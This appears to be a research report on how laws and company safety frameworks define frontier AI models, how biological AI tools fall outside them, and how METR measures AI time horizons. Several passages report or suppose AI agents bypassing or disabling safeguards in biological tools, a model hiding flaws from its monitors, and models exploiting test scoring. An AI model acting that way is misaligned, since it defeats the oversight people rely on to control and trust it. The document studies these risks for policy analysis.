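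The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words, defining a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies cannot easily check a model against that wording, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a measurable criterion. The Commission thought the models and their uses vary too much to list every ability such a model must have. As a guide, it treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

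Training compute, the number of operations used in training, combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and may use benchmarks in future. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22. It raised the threshold after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

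The figure is only a guide, and a model's breadth can override it in either direction. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, even though it produces text.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must meet requirements on documentation and copyright. They must also evaluate a model for serious risks and reduce those risks, but only if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if they are general-purpose.

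The enacted text of California's Senate Bill 53, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. Only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework.

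These limits were partly a political compromise. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee lists changes legislators made to address opposition, including raising the revenue figure from $100 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. Legislators wanted to follow the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. They also acknowledged in the law that less advanced models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require new legislation.

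The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Compute does much better on the first point than a test of dangerous abilities, because a company plans its compute in advance but can only run the test on a trained model.

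New York also uses 10^26, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that were before the US Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations of "advanced AI" under a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before an advanced model is released.

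The FRONTIER Act's coverage depends partly on the type of company. As introduced in July, it required audits and transparency reports from "large frontier developers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill developed from an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which ArcaMax reported would apply to such developers if their revenue exceeded $500 million, the same threshold as California's. Its sponsor has since revised it. Any of the three proposals would cover a specialised biological model only if its definition of an advanced or frontier model depended on dangerous abilities, or on breadth and compute conditions loose enough to include such a model.

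### Breadth without a human standard

AGI definitions usually measure breadth against people. The rules in force do not.

| Rule | Required breadth | Training compute | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, frontier model | "Significant generality", wide range of tasks | No figure | None |
| EU, general-purpose model | "Significant generality", wide range of tasks | Above 10^23 as a guide, with language, image or video output | None |
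| EU, systemic risk | Must be general-purpose | Presumed above 10^25 | None |
| California, frontier model | "Generality of output", wide range of tasks | Above 10^26 | Only in the definition of catastrophic risk |

The word "competently" is the closest the EU definition comes to a human standard, but the Commission does not explain it by reference to people. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" with creating or releasing weapons. It also covers certain acts by a model without meaningful human oversight that would be crimes, such as murder or theft, if a person committed them. Neither comparison with humans helps decide which models are frontier models.

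People influence which tasks count towards breadth. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thought no other kind of output gave a model such a wide range of abilities. By this standard, a genetic model might look narrow even if it handled many tasks across bacteria, plants and animals. Majumdar's argument that generality depends on the mix of tasks applies here, even though nobody is comparing the model's score with a person's.

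Whether a rule should cover only general systems is a separate question from whether generality should be measured against people. A rule could measure generality by counting the benchmarks on which a model does well, with no human comparison, and still leave out a dangerous biological model. A rule that covered any model better than specialists at designing proteins would use a human comparison and include the biological model, however narrow it was.

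### A biological model under these rules

Biological AI models learn patterns from genetic or protein data, much as language models learn them from text. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), they can predict the properties of molecules, assess mutations and generate proteins, genes or longer stretches of a genome. AlphaFold 3, one of the best known, predicts the structures and interactions of biological molecules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of British AI regulation, says such tools have contributed to vaccine development and cancer therapy, but warns that people could also misuse them. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues call these tools "narrow but highly capable".

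A model trained only on DNA sequences with 10^24 operations would exceed the EU's compute threshold for general-purpose models, but it would generate genetic sequences instead of language or pictures. The Commission counts computer code as text but does not mention DNA, and none of its examples is a biological model. The closest examples are models of weather and physical systems, which it excludes, so the DNA model would probably be excluded too. If a court decided that DNA was text, the developer could still argue that the model performed only a narrow set of tasks, as a transcription model does.

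Even if the model counted as general-purpose, its compute would be a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The company would not have to evaluate it for biological dangers unless the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk. In California, its compute would be a hundredth of the threshold for a frontier model, and it would be hard to describe as designed for general output.

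Google's framework applies only to Google, but the company has a direct interest in the question because Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs developed AlphaFold 3. A system that predicts molecular structures does not appear to fit the framework's definition of a frontier model. Google writes that it may check models "not on the frontier" to see whether they need a full assessment, which allows it to examine a biological model but does not require it to.

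### RAND's index of biological tools

The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index of AI-enabled biological tools in 2025. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the two organisations divided the field into eight categories, including protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They then chose 57 of the most advanced and gave each a combined score based on its abilities relevant to misuse and on how mature and available it was.

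RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", indicating high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that they needed a case-by-case assessment. The remaining 29 required no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools (at least eight) were open source, so their developers cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment. The ratings do not establish that anyone could cause a catastrophe with a particular tool. RAND describes existing assessments of the field as mostly static. It is developing the Risk Index Observatory to track new tools continuously, and a calculator that developers can use to assess their own.

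Some developers leave data on dangerous viruses out of their tools' training data, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a study in which researchers got around this safeguard with further training. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, cites experiments suggesting that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards in individual tools.

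Progress is slower than these findings may suggest. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported "steady, incremental progress" in its spring 2026 survey of the field.

### Should the rules reach narrow models?

The case for wider rules is that a dangerous model can be narrow and trained with little compute. Compute roughly indicates how advanced a model is only among models of the same kind, and an attack may depend on a single ability. Zakaria notes that developers can build many biological tools with modest computing power and public data. Lowering California's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore still leave out many of these tools, and the requirement for general output would exclude them even if the threshold were zero.

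One reply is that specialised tools are of little use to people without specialised skills. The Frontier Model Forum explains that users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own scripts and interpret technical results. General models are beginning to do this work for them. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents based on language models could carry out initial interactions with such tools.

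Those agents were not yet as good as experts. Kim and Romero (2026) tested agents on protein design and found that they usually picked suitable tools but examined their designs too superficially and stopped too soon. The agents did substantially better when they were forced to evaluate designs more thoroughly. Lack of skill is therefore a shrinking barrier, because a better procedure can remove part of it without a better model.

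A second reply is that testing the general model will catch the dangers of combining it with a biological tool. If a novice needs a language model to operate the tool, the model's developer can test the two together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this because the pair may have abilities that neither shows alone. Google already says it considers tool use and tries to test the systems people are likely to build with its models. California's law excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

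Together, the two replies offer some reassurance about novices. Novices lack the skill to use the biological tool without a general model, and that model's developer may have tested it. Neither reply addresses experts who use the tool directly. The Frontier Model Forum is also concerned about experts, because better design tools could help them make something worse than they could before.

Testing the general model may also miss some novices. If its developer finishes testing in March and a more powerful biological tool appears in June, the tests will not have covered novices who use the model with that tool. A novice could also use a general model that the law does not cover. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk but not California's threshold for a frontier model.

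The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) raises another objection to wider rules, warning that an overly broad definition of frontier models would burden relatively benign ones. RAND's figures suggest how large the burden could be. A law covering all 1,131 tools would regulate about 87 for every one rated Red. The true ratio may be lower, since RAND rated only 57 of the tools and some of the others might also merit a Red rating. But those 57 were among the most advanced, and half of them needed no immediate action.

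Rules designed for biology may avoid much of this drawback. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whatever software the customer used. The Frontier Model Forum reports that improved screening can detect some AI-altered sequences, but that the methods must keep adapting. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes restricting the small share of biological data most useful for misuse. Producing such data takes money and expertise, while AI is becoming easier to obtain, so the data may be easier to control than the models. In August, RAND proposed nine measures, including protection for both tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

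There is still a case for assessing the most dangerous tools themselves, because restrictions on new data cannot retrieve data that is already public, and screening cannot stop orders placed with companies that don't screen. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes a proposal to identify the tools with the greatest potential for harm, require risk assessments for them and, where appropriate, limit access to researchers with relevant expertise. Regulators would have to specify the worrying abilities in advance. The Commission found it impractical to list abilities for general-purpose models, but a list for biological tools would be much shorter, and RAND's eight categories offer a starting point.

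## The human comparisons written into company thresholds

The rules on coverage barely mention people, but ten of the seventeen thresholds in the main safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe a person or group whom a model helps, matches or replaces.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, and version 3.1 of Google's framework has seven. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has six, a High and a Critical level for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical level, where it could create an unprecedented threat. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting this framework in August 2026. OpenAI's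 *Path to Astra* still used it on 1 September to rate a new model Critical for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with Californian and EU rules. It sorts most risks into three tiers and covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* focuses on larger disasters, with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

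### The thresholds sorted by comparison

Some thresholds appear twice in the table because a model can reach them in either of two ways.

| Comparison | Threshold | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A person or group of limited skill or means is helped | Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" |
| | OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" (of novices) |
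| | Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, two levels | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| | OpenAI, cyber, Tier 2 | "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
| An expert is helped or replaced | Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
| | OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" |
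| Research staff are helped, surpassed or replaced | OpenAI, self-improvement, High | "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| | OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" |
| | Anthropic, automated research | "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" |
| | Google, research automation | "any team of researchers at Google" |
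| Progress is compared with its past rate | Anthropic, automated research | "double the rate of progress" |
| | OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" |
| | Google, research acceleration | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| A model is compared with experts across many tasks | OpenAI, loss of control, Tier 2 | "broadly equivalent to an expert human" |
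| | OpenAI, loss of control, Tier 3 | "superior to the most expert humans" |
| No human comparison | OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | "complete the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" |
| | OpenAI, cyber, High | "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" |
| | OpenAI, cyber, Critical | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" |
| | Google, cyber | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
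| | Google, harmful manipulation | "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" |
| | Google, stealth and situational awareness | "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms" |
| | Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" |

Thresholds in the same group can still refer to different people. OpenAI and Anthropic define the person a model helps in terms of that person's training, while Google uses the person's resources. A virologist with no money would count as a low-resourced actor under Google's framework but not as a novice under OpenAI's.

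The two thresholds for novel weapons also differ. Anthropic's concerns a team that has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes, but lacks one of the few people, perhaps hundreds worldwide, who could lead the work. The model fills that gap, and the weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's threshold assumes that an expert is already present and is met if the model enables that expert to make something new. A model that helped a laboratory's existing world-leading specialist could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without replacing anyone.

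Google has two grades of threshold. A critical capability level is the point at which a model, without added protections, could contribute to severe harm. A tracked capability level, introduced in April 2026, covers harm that is significant but not severe. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both levels refer to the same "low to medium resourced actors" and differ only in how much harm might follow, so evaluators cannot distinguish them by whom the model helps. Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards at both levels. At a critical level it also requires a safety case, which is an argument, open to scrutiny, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

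### The years hidden in the wording

Most of these comparisons depend on a reference point, which the companies often put in brackets or a footnote.

| Reference point | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | OpenAI, biological and chemical, High |
| The best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic, novel weapons |
| OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 | OpenAI, self-improvement, High |
| The pace of AI progress in 2024 | OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical |
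| A world without generative AI | Google, all misuse thresholds |
| "Historical rates", with no dates | Google, research acceleration |
| The pace before AI contributed much to research | Anthropic, automated research |
| None stated | Anthropic, known weapons |

A threshold's meaning depends on its reference point. Suppose AI progress in each year is 40% faster than in the year before. A company that compared each year with the last would never see the pace double. Compared with 2024, progress would be almost twice as fast in 2026 and more than five times as fast in 2029. The 2029 pace would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold if it held for several months.

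In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold also used dates. It referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, according to Anthropic's clarification of the wording that April. Version 3.4 has no dates but still excludes recent AI-assisted progress from its baseline, which is the fastest progress over at least three generations of models to which AI did not contribute significantly.

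The staff a model is compared with can also change. Suppose a company's researchers did 100 kinds of task in 2024. By 2027, models do 80 of them, and the researchers do the remaining 20 plus 30 new ones, such as checking the models' work. A new model that can also do the remaining 20 could replace the 2024 staff but not the 2027 staff. Neither Anthropic nor Google specifies which year's staff a model must replace. Omitting the year may be right if research would stall without the new tasks. Otherwise, the threshold becomes harder to reach each time the researchers take on other work.

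A similar problem remains if the baseline specifies which tools people use but not which people are tested. In the earlier example, a model raised the number of novices who could plan a laboratory procedure from 10 in 100 to 25. Novices who had learned from AI tutors might do better even with the tools of 2021, so that 20 in 100 succeeded without the model. If 25 still succeeded with it, the measured uplift would fall from 15 percentage points to 5, even though just as many novices could plan the procedure with the model.

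Thresholds without a human comparison can also be measured against something that changes. What counts as a "reasonably hardened" target depends on how well organisations defend their computers at the time. If defences improve, a model with unchanged abilities may drop below OpenAI's High level, which is sensible because the model has become less dangerous.

A company can also exclude a comparison from a threshold but use it later, when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but it may consider what other public models can already do when it makes that decision. If a rival has released a similar model with weak safeguards, Google's own release may add little risk. Anthropic permits the same kind of argument, but if the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust,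 a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the risk report. The industry's standard of acceptable risk can therefore drift even when a fixed baseline keeps the threshold from doing so.

### Do the thresholds wait for human-level generality?

Ten of the seventeen thresholds concern misuse, and none of them requires AGI or all-round human ability. Six describe the help that a particular kind of attacker would need, and the other four, on cyberattacks and manipulation, specify no level of human skill. A model could cross either of Anthropic's weapons thresholds while failing at ordinary office work. The strong claim is that human-level definitions make safeguards start at the wrong time or for the wrong systems. If this means that companies are waiting for human-level generality, it is false for the misuse thresholds.

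The human comparison could still be slightly inaccurate. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. Read literally, it omits weapons that no specialist could design. Anthropic would presumably still count a model that could help create one, and OpenAI's wording covers this case directly because it refers to a model enabling an expert.

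The strong claim better fits OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to evade detection reliably and have an impact broadly equal to an expert's on complex, sustained tasks. Tier 3 requires a model to surpass the best experts on most complex projects.

A model that reviews code inside an AI company might be poor at long, open-ended projects but good at hiding flaws from the systems that monitor it. On a literal reading of OpenAI's tiers, it would stay below Tier 2. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI could apply, since it depends on how far people rely on a system, what the system has access to, and whether it has a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. Google's tracked level for stealth could also apply, because it requires only that Google cannot rule out the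 model significantly undermining human control. These two thresholds, which don't use a human comparison, could catch a model that a broad comparison with experts might miss, though Google's would probably also produce more false alarms.

This argument concerns wording, and there is no known case in which OpenAI's tiers delayed a safeguard. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except for self-improvement, and Tier 2 allows for "relative strengths and weaknesses". The company also bases its decisions on all the evidence, and has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it. Its *Preparedness Framework* separately lists the ability to undermine safeguards as a subject for research, without referring to experts.

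Replacing a whole research staff also requires breadth, though only within one profession. A model that did nine-tenths of the work might greatly speed up research without fully replacing anyone. Google's wording is also ambiguous, since automating the work of "any team" could mean one team or every team. Google recommends its strictest security measures at this level, which suggests that it means every team.

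Google and Anthropic each also have a test based on the pace of progress, which would catch an uneven model that sped up research. But such a test may give a later warning. Google's applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress, so the acceleration must already have happened. OpenAI calls its test of pace a lagging indicator and the superhuman research scientist a leading one, so without the human comparison it would lose its earlier signal. Anthropic's test also counts progress that the company expects, which allowed it to declare the threshold met in November 2026, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported.

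Companies may later adopt a more general comparison with people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be.

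A single score for general ability would have the same drawbacks as a capability index, but this proposal has a clearer reason to compare models with people. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which depends on people's abilities as well as the models'. The limits could loosen as human abilities grow, so the moving baseline is deliberate here.

### Why companies compare models with people

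The simplest reason to define a threshold by human comparison is that a company needs to know which attackers its safeguards must stop. Google uses the actors in its weapons threshold to decide how well to protect a model's weights. The groups that would gain most from the model have low to medium resources, so Google thinks they are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of sophisticated theft, and it recommends a middle level of security. Anthropic writes that it chose a well-funded team as its comparison because such teams would be realistic attackers. A security team could not tell from a score on a biology test which attackers to plan for.

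Another reason is that many would-be attackers lack expertise. Anthropic describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential. If that is right, a model that can replace the expert removes the main barrier, and human expertise is the correct measure. But the barrier could change, as "currently" implies. Once experts' knowledge is widely available, the main barrier might be equipment or materials, and a threshold based on expertise would no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

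OpenAI notes that a nuclear attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment as well as expert knowledge, much of it classified. It has no threshold for models that could help a novice build a nuclear weapon, and is still researching how best to assess the risk.

A company's own employees are also a convenient comparison for AI research. Google does not expect any other group to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research, so it may judge how close a model is to its research thresholds partly by whether its own research has accelerated, rather than relying entirely on artificial tests. By contrast, an outside attacker might put more effort into drawing out a model's biological abilities than the company did in its tests.

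Companies probably also use human comparisons because they are easy to understand. A legislator or journalist can picture a science graduate getting expert help, but would need someone to explain what circumventing basic oversight means. However, the familiar wording can make a threshold seem more precise than it is. For example, "significantly help" doesn't specify how many more graduates must succeed.

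A threshold that describes a feat instead of a person is not necessarily better. Anthropic's original policy required stricter safeguards for models capable of "autonomous replication", meaning they could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that the abilities, at the level it first considered, did not justify the stricter safeguards.

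### Thresholds without fixed tests

Anthropic has admitted that it cannot specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold. This admission followed several years of changes to how it makes that decision. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they could miss new risks or raise an alarm too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Instead, staff had to make a case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

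Version 3, in February 2026, made the safeguards more flexible as well. Earlier versions had "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of required controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, so it now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk and which attackers that argument should cover. The policy's main table has three columns: the thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it recommends for the whole industry.

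Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some of its promises depend on what its competitors have. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

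Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a report on the risks of its models, including whether it thinks they have crossed any thresholds. Williams and Freund say these reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Without fixed tests, an outsider who disagrees with a report has to argue from the threshold's wording, and terms such as "fully substitute" can be interpreted in many ways. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

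The wording of the research threshold matters especially because Anthropic also uses it to define a "highly capable" model. If a risk report covers such a model and the public version omits important information, the company must have at least one outside reviewer examine the full report. Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead also depends on that definition. If Anthropic is late to decide that models can replace its research staff or have doubled the pace of progress, the outside review and the delay in development could also start late.

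## Human baselines and human task times in evaluation suites

A company without fixed tests still needs evidence about how close a model is to a threshold, and much of that evidence comes from tests that people have also taken. Evaluators may record people's scores as a human baseline, or the time people take as a measure of task difficulty.

### How evaluators make a human baseline

Evaluators establish a human baseline by recruiting people, giving them the test under set conditions and summarising the results. For METR's tests of software skills, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who averaged about five years of relevant experience. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier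 AI Models*, they generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asked them to work as quickly as possible.

Nearly all the hours went into 558 attempts at the longer tasks, at about four and a half hours each. Only 286 succeeded. A failure doesn't always mean the task was beyond the person, because time limits and pay also affect results. Someone on an hourly rate has little reason to hurry, while someone who earns a bonus only for success may abandon a task that looks slow.

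Other baselines come from very few people. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions on everyday reasoning. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the true average could be between about 76% and 91%. The benchmark's owners once stated on its website that people outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since crossed this out. The 1.8-point gap was too small to support the claim with so few participants.

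In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist they had developed. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models, although researchers often call models "superhuman".

Better reporting would let readers judge a baseline for themselves. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and, if they are described as "experts", their field. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores.

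### Novice, expert or team

Whether a model counts as "human-level" can depend on which people it is compared with. Suppose a novice solves 20% of a set of laboratory-planning problems and an expert solves 60%. If three experts work separately and their successes are independent, the share of problems that at least one expert solves is 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%. For three novices, the share is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%. A model that solves 70% therefore does better than a novice, three novices or an expert, but much worse than a team of three experts who can recognise a correct answer. Real teams would gain less, since experts tend to get stuck on the same problems.

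Familiarity with the work matters as much as expertise. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to contractors and to the people who maintained the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A problem that takes a contractor five hours might therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour, so the length of task a model is credited with solving depends on which group was timed.

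Both answers are valid, but they suit different threats. The contractor is the better comparison for an outsider who breaks into an unfamiliar computer system, and the maintainer is the better one for a model that replaces a company's own engineers.

### How the time horizon works

METR measures AI ability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. The calculation has four steps.

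1. Choose tasks of very different lengths that a computer can score automatically. The original 170 included picking out a particular type of file (3 seconds), fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and making a financial program run far faster (8 hours).
2. Time skilled people on each task and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates.
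3. Have the model attempt each task several times (METR now uses six), and check whether it succeeded by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.
4. Fit a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses for its index, to the model's successes and failures.

The curve has this formula:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = slope × log₂(50% horizon / task length)

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so a task half as long as the horizon is one doubling below it. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling, the curve gives these probabilities:

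| Task length in human time | x | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.6 | 99% |
| 1 hour | 2.8 | 94% |
| 4 hours | 1.4 | 80% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 64 hours | −1.4 | 20% |

The same model thus has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, an 80% horizon of about 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because those would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could greatly change the result.

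A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Current figures

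Time horizons have grown from seconds to most of a working day or more. The figure for GPT-2 comes from the newsletter Understanding AI, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the method's designers. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the range for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

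| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | about 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. On the larger task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The older tasks gave 109 days for models since 2024, so the choice of tasks alone changed that estimate by about a fifth.

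The last interval in the table is wide because Opus 4.6 succeeded at most of the tasks. Estimating a curve's midpoint requires failures as well as successes, so if a model passes nearly every task, a midpoint of 20 hours fits almost as well as one of 60. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. Small statistical choices also matter more for recent models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut these models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

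The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, having five people attempt a task that takes a month of full-time work (about 160 hours) would cost $80,000, and some of them would probably fail. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for the very long tasks are more often guesses. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, complained that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for earlier models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon noticeably. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems, which companies were already training their models to solve.

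Uncertainty about human task times affects the estimated length of time horizons much more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with several treatments of the human data, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

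METR averages only the successful human attempts at a task. If two people finish in 4 hours and two others give up after 10, METR's average is 4 hours, even though the task would take a typical participant longer. Counting the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR believes its timings overstate how long professionals would take at their usual jobs, because its participants knew so little about each project beforehand.

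The growth rate could also be biased if stronger participants tended to take the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded to these problems with new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results relevant to whether AI could speed up AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, while others are open-ended and require judgment.

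Progress remained exponential on tasks that a computer can check, but the results were less clear on open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

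Open-ended work is hard to measure partly because it has no answer key. A program can test whether code works, but an expert has to spend time judging whether an evaluation is worth using, and two experts may disagree. The hours spent on a task also don't measure the quality of the work, since a researcher can spend a week on a bad idea. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

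The same difference affects what models learn, because reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, works best where success is easy to check. Companies can therefore improve models fastest on the kinds of task that evaluators can measure most easily. A time horizon based on those tasks will tend to overstate ability on other tasks.

### One model, many horizons

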